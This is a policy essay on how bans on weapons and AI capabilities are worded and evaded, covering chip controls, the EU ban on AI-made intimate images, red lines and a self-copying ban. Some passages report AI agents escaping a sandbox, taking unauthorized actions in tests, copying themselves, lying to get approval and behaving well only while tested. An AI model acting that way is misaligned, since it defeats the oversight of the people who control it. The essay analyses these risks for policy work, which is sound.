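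The cluster munitions ban is a counterexample to this erosion. Its limits on the number and weight of submunitions date from 2008, and monitors have not confirmed any use by a member country after it joined. Those limits describe the weapon itself, whereas a chip's processing score is only a proxy for what its buyer can do with it.

Quick revision also works in both directions, as the easier licensing of the H200 showed.

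### Who interprets the words

The ABM Treaty is the strongest support for the claim that an independent interpreter matters more than precise wording. Clear wording didn't stop the Reagan administration from reinterpreting the treaty, but outside pressure, mainly from Congress, kept the tests within the earlier interpretation. Congress was not neutral, but it didn't answer to the president.

The chip rules count against the idea that a definition needs an independent interpreter to hold. The Commerce Department interpreted its own regulation, but either side could calculate a chip's score, so there was little need for an independent body to do it. An independent body may also leave the question open. The European Court of Human Rights ruled on the Moscow theatre siege without deciding whether the gas was a chemical weapon.

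There is less evidence for this claim than for the others, because few of these bans had an independent body with the power to rule on their meaning. A ban's meaning usually shifted when the party that wanted the change also interpreted the ban. But governments have also interpreted the laser protocol for themselves, and it has held so far. If a challenge to Italy's stadium decree reaches the EU's Court of Justice, it will be a better test than any of the older cases.

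### Military usefulness and verification

Scharre and Lamberth rank military value first and put much less weight on definitions. In their account, governments weigh that value against how horrible the weapon seems. A ban still needs a clear line, the practical ability to obey it and a way to check that others are obeying it. It also helps if only a few countries have to agree. Governments have given up gas but kept nuclear weapons, which cause far more suffering, because nuclear weapons are so much more useful to them.

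This explanation predicted the mine ban withdrawals, which could not have been predicted from the ban's wording. In 2022, they noted that Finland had talked about leaving the treaty in 2014, and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine might change how neighbouring countries viewed a weapon with clear military value. Finland gave notice of withdrawal in 2025. Usefulness also explains the failure of the Hague declaration, the end of the ABM Treaty and the survival of the laser ban better than wording does. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Hoover Institution, concludes that when a technology becomes central to military power, "efforts to ban it usually collapse."

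It is hard to judge a weapon's usefulness separately from whether armies gave it up. Scharre and Lamberth judge gas on its effects in battle, and say it does have military value. The threat of it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which make it harder to breathe, see and aim.

Lamberth and Scharre explain the restraint partly by fear of retaliation. Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against powers that could retaliate in kind, and the Syrian government used it against people who couldn't. They also cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which one side's violation almost always led to violations by the other. Fear of retaliation explains Syria's conduct much better than the treaty's definition does. Policing has no obvious equivalent, since officers don't have to fear that the people they scan will use facial recognition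 on them. This may be one reason the facial recognition bans came under pressure so quickly.

Verification explains less about which definitions held than usefulness does. Accusations about very small nuclear tests remain unresolved because such tests are hard to verify. But Syria violated the treaty with the most elaborate inspections, and the laser protocol and the Geneva Protocol have no inspectors, as Scharre and Lamberth acknowledge. They think it can be enough for rivals to be able to detect violations themselves.

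### Stigma

Richard Price, a political scientist, has argued since the 1990s that people came to see gas as something a civilized country doesn't use, and that this stigma restrained governments. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, point out that the United States didn't use gas against Japanese troops in the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands, although it would have been very effective and Japan posed no threat of retaliating in kind. Armies were also poorly prepared for gas warfare in 1939, which suggests a practical explanation, but Price and Tannenwald argue that moral and legal opposition was a major reason they hadn't prepared.

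They also think the stigma owed a lot to luck. After the First World War, the American and British chemical industries exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and preserve the armies' gas departments. The campaign frightened the public so much that it led to new demands for a ban.

Stigma explains how governments respond to accusations better than wording does. In 1915, Germany argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with artillery. Iraq used gas in the 1980s but never tried to defend it as humane, and Syria denied using it at all. Stigma also helps explain why the Pentagon cancelled a laser that its lawyers were prepared to defend, and perhaps why no country ever asked for a peaceful nuclear explosion under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

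In *taboo or not taboo 2*, Price (2013) argued that the outcry over a gas attack in Syria with about 1,400 victims had strengthened the taboo against chemical weapons. He wrote that a norm can remain valid after a violation, depending on how the violator justifies the act and how others respond. Governments had largely ignored Iraq's chemical attacks in the 1980s, but they pressed Syria into joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. Price's optimism now looks only half right. Governments still deny using chemical weapons, but investigators have since confirmed chlorine attacks in Syria and tear gas in Ukrainian trenches.

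The stigma also depends partly on definitions. Price and Tannenwald list Vietnam among the wars in which nobody used chemical weapons, although American forces used thousands of tonnes of CS tear gas there. The listing is correct only if tear gas isn't a chemical weapon, which governments disputed. And the stigma has protected some people better than others. Italy defended its use of gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s by claiming that Ethiopia wasn't a civilized nation.

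### The argument that won the ban

The argument for a ban can also affect how long the ban lasts. Campaigns against mines and cluster munitions relied heavily on the rule that armies must distinguish between soldiers and civilians. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer observe that opponents of autonomous weapons have borrowed this argument, which would no longer support a ban once the weapons could tell a soldier from a civilian. They would make human dignity the main argument instead.

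The reasons given for facial recognition bans explain some of the pressure on them better than their wording does, because those reasons can weaken as technology improves. Wrongful matches were a persuasive reason for a ban in 2019, but London's police now report very few false alerts. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons has the same weakness because it rests on Claude's unreliability. Just Security found the same problem in the claim that laser blindness was incurable.

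Framing explains less about the mine ban. The same argument has lasted fairly well there because soldiers and civilians alike can set off even a self-destructing mine while it is live. The dignity argument still applies when the technology improves, but inspectors can't measure dignity.

### A small and famous sample

Fifteen cases are too few to separate these explanations. The laser ban fits nearly all of them, because the weapon was unpopular and not very useful, and the ban was narrow and left armies with substitutes. The cases also aren't independent. The Chemical Weapons Convention built on the Geneva Protocol, and the mine ban probably made the cluster munitions ban possible.

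Well-known cases are also a biased sample. Historians and journalists write about evasions such as the chlorine at Ypres and the chip built to fit the rules. If a company drops a planned product because its lawyers say it would be illegal, there may be no public record, so definitions probably succeed more often than the table suggests. Successful evasion can also stay out of public view, as it did in New Orleans until a newspaper investigated.

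A bigger sample helps only a little. Scharre and Lamberth list more than 40 attempts at arms control, going back to ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows, and rate most of them by whether they restrained anyone. But whether a ban restrained armies doesn't show how well it was worded. For instance, they count the ABM Treaty as a success during the Cold War, even though a president's lawyers reinterpreted it. We also can't test whether a better-drafted Hague declaration would have changed what happened in 1915.

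### Do these comparisons mislead for AI?

Many researchers think lessons from arms control transfer badly to AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and collected the main objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies develop much of it, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is.

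Crootof made this case more specifically in 2015. She combined her own study of weapons bans with one by Sean Watts and identified twelve conditions that help a ban succeed, such as that the weapon is ineffective, that substitutes are available and that others can identify violations. Only one of the twelve, pressure from campaigners, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) likewise rates AI as harder to control than nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on most of eight dimensions, though these ratings are one author's qualitative judgments.

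Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two things are quite different, because we learn something by finding out why inspections that work for uranium would fail for software. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) defends the nuclear comparison on narrower grounds. It concedes that no historical analogy fits AI perfectly, but argues that nuclear arms control offers the longest record of hostile superpowers building agreements they could verify.

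The objections are strongest against copying treaty institutions, because a treaty that depends on counting stockpiles is of little use if the banned thing is a file. The objections are weaker against lessons about wording, because a government lawyer can exploit "intentionally" in a contract for a language model much as another exploited "specifically designed" in a treaty on lasers. The facial recognition bans, the chip controls and the companies' limits concern AI directly, so they aren't analogies, but the oldest dates only from 2018.

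The older cases are probably too reassuring, because software is easier to change than hardware. Lamberth and Scharre point out that if a permitted system differs from a banned one only in its software, a government could pass an inspection and install an update after the inspectors leave. Nvidia at least had to design and manufacture a new chip to get under the American limits.

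## Defining a prohibited AI capability

A developer can change what an AI model can do without changing the model's software. A chatbot given a password and a command line can do things on a server that it couldn't do before. Better prompts or more time to reason can have the same effect. An AI capability depends on the model, its tools, its instructions and the user's skill, whereas an engineer can measure how much pressure sets off a captured mine by testing the mine alone.

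Testers also find it much easier to prove that a capability is present than that it is absent. Suppose a model succeeds at a banned task once in 200 attempts. Testers who run 20 trials have a 90 per cent chance of seeing no success. They would need about 600 trials to be 95 per cent sure of seeing one, and a cleverer prompt might still raise the success rate.

Drafters also cannot easily work out in advance how large a model has to be before it becomes dangerous. Developers can forecast fairly well how a bigger model will perform in pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Forecasting how the model will do on particular tasks is much harder, as *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* explains.

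A dangerous ability usually comes with useful ones. A model needs much the same skills to repair a hospital's server as to break into it. A government can ban blinding lasers and still allow laser rangefinders, but a ban on hacking ability might take a repair assistant off the market unless the law accepts safeguards in place of removing the ability.

### What governments have banned so far

Most governments have avoided these problems by banning particular uses of AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examined the rules of the EU and other places that have no leading AI developer, which excluded the United States and China. It found 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI, of which 90 concerned a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the use bans were legally binding, compared with a fifth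 of the capability bans.

None of the 127 specified how capable a system had to be before the ban applied. Only one covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covered offensive hacking. Governments with the same concern wrote very different rules. To prevent loss of control over AI, ethics guidance in the United Arab Emirates says AI systems should not autonomously hurt or deceive people, the Australian state of New South Wales asks about limits on self-replication and kill switches, and India's guidelines call for a human to approve critical actions.

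Schwab and colleagues see the focus on uses as a weakness, because a regulator can test for a capability before release but has to wait for misuse to happen. They are right in principle, but somebody needs the power to run the test and act on the result. More than half of the prohibitions didn't specify who would notice a breach. Of the rest, only 14 per cent, or about eight prohibitions, named a monitor other than the regulated party. Banning uses is also easier for these governments, since they can punish a local user more easily than a developer in California.

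### The EU's ban on sexual imagery

The EU's newest prohibition, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), comes closer to banning a capability. It amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied only since 2 December 2026, so courts have had no time to interpret it.

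The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) shows that member states had disagreed about how to define the banned systems. France wanted to ban systems "designed to" generate such content. That would have covered apps built to undress people in photographs, but probably not Grok, the general-purpose chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Spain had demanded a ban because Grok mass-produced intimate images, and it proposed covering any system "with the objective, or the effect" of creating a false intimate scene, if significant harm was likely. Spain's definition would have covered Grok, but it might also have made a careful developer liable for a rare failure. Ireland supported a ban but warned about unintended consequences.

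The final text combines a purpose test with a capability test. A provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market or into service, breaks the ban in either of two situations:

- making the prohibited material is the system's intended purpose;
- the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse.

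A deployer, meaning an organization that uses the system, breaks the ban only if it uses the system for the purpose of making such material. A clothing shop whose virtual fitting room accidentally produces a nude picture does not break the ban, even if the software lacked proper safeguards. The AI Act doesn't count people as deployers when they use AI for private, non-professional reasons, so criminal law applies instead when a teenager at home uses AI to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph.

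This wording should defeat simple relabelling. If the maker of an undressing app renames it an "outfit changer", a regulator no longer has to prove the real purpose. It can upload photographs, see whether the app repeatedly produces nude pictures, and then examine the safeguards, all without waiting for a victim. But the ban doesn't prohibit the underlying ability. According to the Regulation's recitals, which explain its articles, it should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to make images.

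Most of the arguments will be about the safeguards. Article 5 requires them to "reliably prevent" the material, but the recitals treat them as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. If an image generator refuses direct requests but a roundabout prompt gets past the filter one time in 50, the provider can argue that the filter blocks 98 per cent of such attempts. The regulator can reply that someone who tries 50 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting the picture. A court would have to decide whether "reliably" applies to each attempt or to a user who keeps trying.

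"State of the art" also depends on what other companies do. If the whole industry uses weak filters, a provider can claim that its own weak filter is normal. The requirement that the filter demonstrably work limits this defence, though how far again depends on how much reduction is sufficient.

Models that anyone can download are an even harder case. A user may be able to remove a model's refusals with a little more training, and the developer will call this a "significant technical modification". That argument is weaker if someone else publishes a file that removes the refusals in one click. Under the recitals, which corrections are reasonable also depends on how the system was released, and a developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded. This is fair to the developer, but it means that releasing a model openly may reduce what the developer is legally expected to do after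 someone finds a way around the safeguards.

A company could also build a system to stay just outside the definition. The recitals exclude realistic pictures of partly nude people if no intimate parts are visible and no sexual activity is shown, so this ban would generally allow a tool that puts strangers into bikinis. The definition therefore omits a humiliating use of the technology, but the drafters needed some limit if they wanted to permit ordinary fashion pictures.

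### Red lines and outcomes

Proposals for international red lines focus more on capabilities. Chinese and Western scientists proposed five at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024. One was that no AI system should "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The others covered seeking power, helping people develop weapons of mass destruction, carrying out damaging cyberattacks, and misleading designers or regulators about any of these dangers.

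The five prohibitions cover both capabilities and actions. The scientists ruled out AI systems that can copy themselves, an ability a regulator could test for before release. They also ruled out power-seeking, which they defined as actions that "unduly" increase an AI system's influence. Someone would have to watch for those actions and decide how much influence was due.

In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. According to Schwab and colleagues, the campaign found the most support for red lines in six areas, including loss of control, hacking and help with weapons of mass destruction. It called for independent experts to test models before deployment and an international body to audit compliance. Agreeing on the areas is useful, but a government could support a ban on "loss of control" and then argue for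 years about what the term means.

Some campaigners want to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as any AI that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, an essay from September 2025, argues that such a rule can't apply until it is too late to enforce. The essay recommends banning earlier capabilities, such as replicating autonomously, gathering resources at scale or deceiving people systematically, and making developers liable whatever they intended. It predicts that if safety researchers don't write these definitions, policymakers will choose something easy to measure, such as computing power, and company lawyers will find ways around it.

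The essay's objection is sound for a rule that requires actual harm. It is weaker against a rule that bans systems able to cause that harm, since a court can judge a danger before it happens, though it would need some evidence. The essay also treats nuclear limits as a model, listing 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. But international inspectors use the plutonium and uranium quantities as rough estimates of the material a country would need for a bomb, not as limits on what countries may own. The missile figures come from a voluntary export arrangement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans nuclear explosive devices without any number, and the quantities help inspectors decide where to look. AI rules could use numbers in the same way.

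### A draft treaty on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a draft treaty meant to combine a broad ban with numbers that inspectors can check. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. They define superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

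Nobody could safely test a model for artificial superintelligence, so the draft treaty adds a legal presumption. If someone exceeds the treaty's limits without authorization, the work "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The inspector then only has to prove how much computation the developer used, and the developer can't avoid the prohibition by claiming another purpose.

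| Activity | Limit in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | Banned above 10^24 operations; needs approval and monitoring above 10^22 |
| Training an existing model further | Banned above 10^23 operations |
| Running AI chips without monitoring | No more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s in one cluster |

The limit on chips is meant to make illegal training too slow to be worthwhile. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so they would take two years to reach the ban's threshold of 10^24 operations. But they would reach the approval threshold of 10^22 in about a week, or two weeks at half speed, and nobody would be monitoring the chips. The draft therefore protects the outright ban much better than the requirement for approval.

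Scher and colleagues cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the blinding laser protocol as precedents, the latter because it banned a technology before armies had fielded it. They recognize that the laser protocol's wording wouldn't stop someone from testing or accidentally creating a banned technology, so the first article of their proposed ban also forbids activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence. These precedents suggest that governments can agree to such a ban, though no known case has tested the laser protocol's wording.

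The draft's definition of AI covers any computer system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning. Its drafters admit that this may be too broad, since it could include a spellchecker. But a ban on only today's machine learning would give researchers a reason to look for a method it didn't cover.

The compute limits also have a gap, because they count operations that change a model's parameters but not the computation a finished model uses to reason before it answers. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that such reasoning was weakening the assumption behind many AI laws that developers improve models mainly by training bigger ones.

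The treaty's numerical limits could at least be revised quickly. The head of its technical body could change them immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, whereas American officials took a year to respond to Nvidia's redesigned chips. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it, and the council's initial members, the United States and China, would each have a veto. If either government was profiting from a new training method, it could veto the tighter limit and let it expire.

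### Measuring intelligence by perplexity

OpenAI has suggested limiting a different number, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers track it (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Log-perplexity is the average of −log(p) over the text, where p is the probability the model assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word) before seeing it. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and a better model would score lower.

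Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a score of about 0.68 to 0.7, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on all leading AI companies to accept shared limits that could loosen as safeguards improved. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

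Perplexity has one clear advantage over computing power as the basis for a limit. If a developer learns to train the same model with half the computation, it can then train a more capable model under a compute limit, but not under a perplexity limit. A METR employee made this point in a reaction quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

However, companies can't compare their scores directly. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with values of −log(p) that add up to 90 for each. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their averages are 0.69 and 0.5, and the second model appears much more capable. Dividing the total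 by the number of characters instead would fix this, but developers would still have to use the same test passages and keep them out of the training data.

A company could also stay within a perplexity limit by deliberately making its model's score worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it could stay within the limit. They still think a perplexity limit would be good, though less good than some alternatives, and that it could be part of a larger set of rules.

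The most serious problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to teach it to solve problems and act as an assistant. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining score. On a measure of capability, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's pretraining scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A perplexity limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 would therefore have allowed most of the progress OpenAI made in that time.

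Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's scores and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He added that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. According to Lorica's summary of the reply, Anthropic also warned that companies could spend the waiting period finding better training methods, so progress might jump when the limit was lifted.

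These objections are much stronger against using perplexity to define what is forbidden than against using it to decide when to test. A sudden improvement in perplexity is a good reason to examine a model closely, even if nobody can tell from it what the model will be able to do.

### Autonomous weapons at the UN

Diplomats have argued over similar definitions for more than a decade in talks on autonomous weapons, under the convention that contains the blinding laser protocol. The Red Cross's broad definition covers any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. This includes some systems that warships already use to shoot down missiles, so navies would want exemptions.

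In 2018 China proposed a much narrower definition, under which a weapon was unacceptable only if it was lethal, operated without any human control throughout its task, could not be switched off, killed indiscriminately and learned in ways that went beyond human expectations. A manufacturer could avoid a ban on such weapons by adding an off switch. Few armies would want a weapon they couldn't stop, so the ban would have required them to give up very little, although China may have been looking for something every government could reject.

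On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Governments may accept a broader definition if the rules don't bind them, which would make agreement easier but less valuable. Schwab and colleagues found a similar pattern in national AI policy, where definitions of general-purpose AI were mostly in guidance and strategy documents.

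### One ban, five drafts

Suppose a legislature wants to ban AI that copies itself without human approval. It fears that a model could move its own files to a rented server and start running there, where its developer could no longer switch it off. The drafters could write the ban in at least five ways.

| Kind of definition | Draft |
|---|---|
| List | "No one may run a model named in Annex A." |
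| Design-intent test | "No one may make an AI system specifically designed to copy itself without human approval." |
| Effects test | "An operator is liable if its AI system copies itself without human approval." |
| Numerical threshold | "No one may train a model using more than 10^25 operations." |
| Capability test with safeguards | "No one may release an AI system able to copy itself without human approval, unless adequate safeguards reliably prevent this." |

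The list of banned models in Annex A gives developers clear notice of what is illegal. But a company could train a banned model for one more day, release it under a new name and argue that it isn't the model on the list. The list would also forbid running a named model on an isolated computer, where it couldn't copy itself to another machine.

The design-intent test misses almost every developer the legislature is worried about. A model that can write code and manage servers may be able to work out how to move its own files, even though nobody designed it to. A prosecutor who obtained the company's emails would find plans for a coding assistant, not a self-copying system. The ban would also cover researchers who deliberately built a self-copying system inside a sealed network to learn how to stop one.

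Under **the effects test**, a prosecutor does not have to prove anyone's state of mind. But the test applies only after the model has copied itself, perhaps to a server that nobody can find. It could also cover ordinary cloud computing. Suppose a company lets its model manage its servers, and the model starts 40 more copies of itself when demand rises. An employee approved the general arrangement months ago, but nobody approved those 40 copies.

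The word "approval" also creates a gap, because a model could give an engineer a false reason for the copy and the engineer could approve it. The word "copy" creates another, because a model could train a different model to continue its work and the operator could argue that a successor isn't a copy. The scientists in Beijing anticipated that argument by including new systems of similar or greater ability in their red line.

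The numerical threshold is easy to apply, but the amount of training is only loosely related to whether a model can copy itself. The draft would ban a huge model that predicts the shapes of proteins and can't operate a computer, but allow a smaller model that can copy itself because its users gave it good tools. Copying doesn't need much hardware. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits in the memory of three H100 chips.

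**The capability test** comes closest to what the legislature wants and resembles the EU's rule on sexual imagery. But its use of the word "release" is a mistake, because a model can escape before the company releases it. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox meant to isolate it.

The result also depends heavily on the test. If testers give the model a password for an outside server, many harmless coding assistants may succeed. If testers withhold it, they may clear a model that could have found the password itself. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when someone is testing them, so a model might behave well only during the test. Testing can also be dangerous. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported 19 cases, across ten rounds of tests, in which AI agents took unauthorized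 action against real systems or people.

A better law would combine several of these definitions and name someone to revise the details:

1. No company may train, run or release an AI system able to copy itself, or create a working successor, on a computer outside the company's control without informed approval from a named employee. The ban does not apply if safeguards reliably prevent this.
2. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations, or that passes a published test of server management, counts as able to do this until an independent tester finds otherwise.
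3. A company may let a model start copies on the company's own computers, up to a number that a named employee has approved in advance. Researchers may study self-copying in a sealed network if they notify the regulator first.
4. The national AI institute may tighten the tests and the threshold immediately for 90 days, after which the legislature must confirm the change. It may loosen them only after publishing its reasons and giving six months' notice.

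Under this law, the 40 extra copies are lawful if an employee had approved a maximum of 50. The false explanation to the engineer doesn't help the company, because the approval wasn't informed. The developer of the protein model has to pay for a test but can then carry on. A company that keeps its training just below 10^25 operations avoids the automatic presumption, which affects only the burden of proof, but the ban still applies if the model can copy itself.

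The institute can tighten the rules quickly because a new technique might make thousands of models dangerous within days. Loosening them takes longer because the companies that want weaker rules will usually have more money and lawyers than anyone who objects. This difference in speed doesn't guarantee good decisions. An institute that depended on developers for funding or model access might be lenient with those developers, and a legislature could let every emergency change lapse.

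Some disputes would remain. A company that publishes its model for anyone to download can no longer name the employee who approves each copy, so the drafters would have to either ban open release of capable models or accept that the rule stops applying to the original developer after release. Courts would also have to decide how much of a model's ability a successor needs to count as "working".

### Drawing the line too early

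Even a well-drafted ban may forbid harmless systems if legislators write it before anyone understands the danger. The draft superintelligence treaty limits training to 10^24 operations, which some existing models had already exceeded. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Anyone can download either model, and neither has caused a catastrophe. Under the treaty, nobody could train another model on that scale, even for medicine or science.

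Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would sacrifice useful AI. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they believe that setting it too high could lead to human extinction. Someone who thinks that risk is remote will see the same limit as sacrificing a great deal of useful AI for little benefit. Better drafting can't settle this disagreement, because it is mostly about how likely and how reversible the harm is.

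Reversibility matters for narrower bans too. There is good reason to accept more false alarms in a ban on self-copying than in most other rules, because a new law may not bring a model back under control once it has copied itself to computers around the world. If the EU's rule on sexual imagery turns out to be too weak, people will suffer serious harm, but regulators can still tighten it.

A ban that covers too many harmless systems creates pressure for exemptions, and not every company that asks for one will be harmless. Letting developers prove that a particular system is safe is better than exempting a whole industry. This works well for a model that predicts protein shapes, because its developer can easily show that it has no way to operate a computer. It works much less well for a coding assistant, because customers pay for the same skills that the ban is meant to control.
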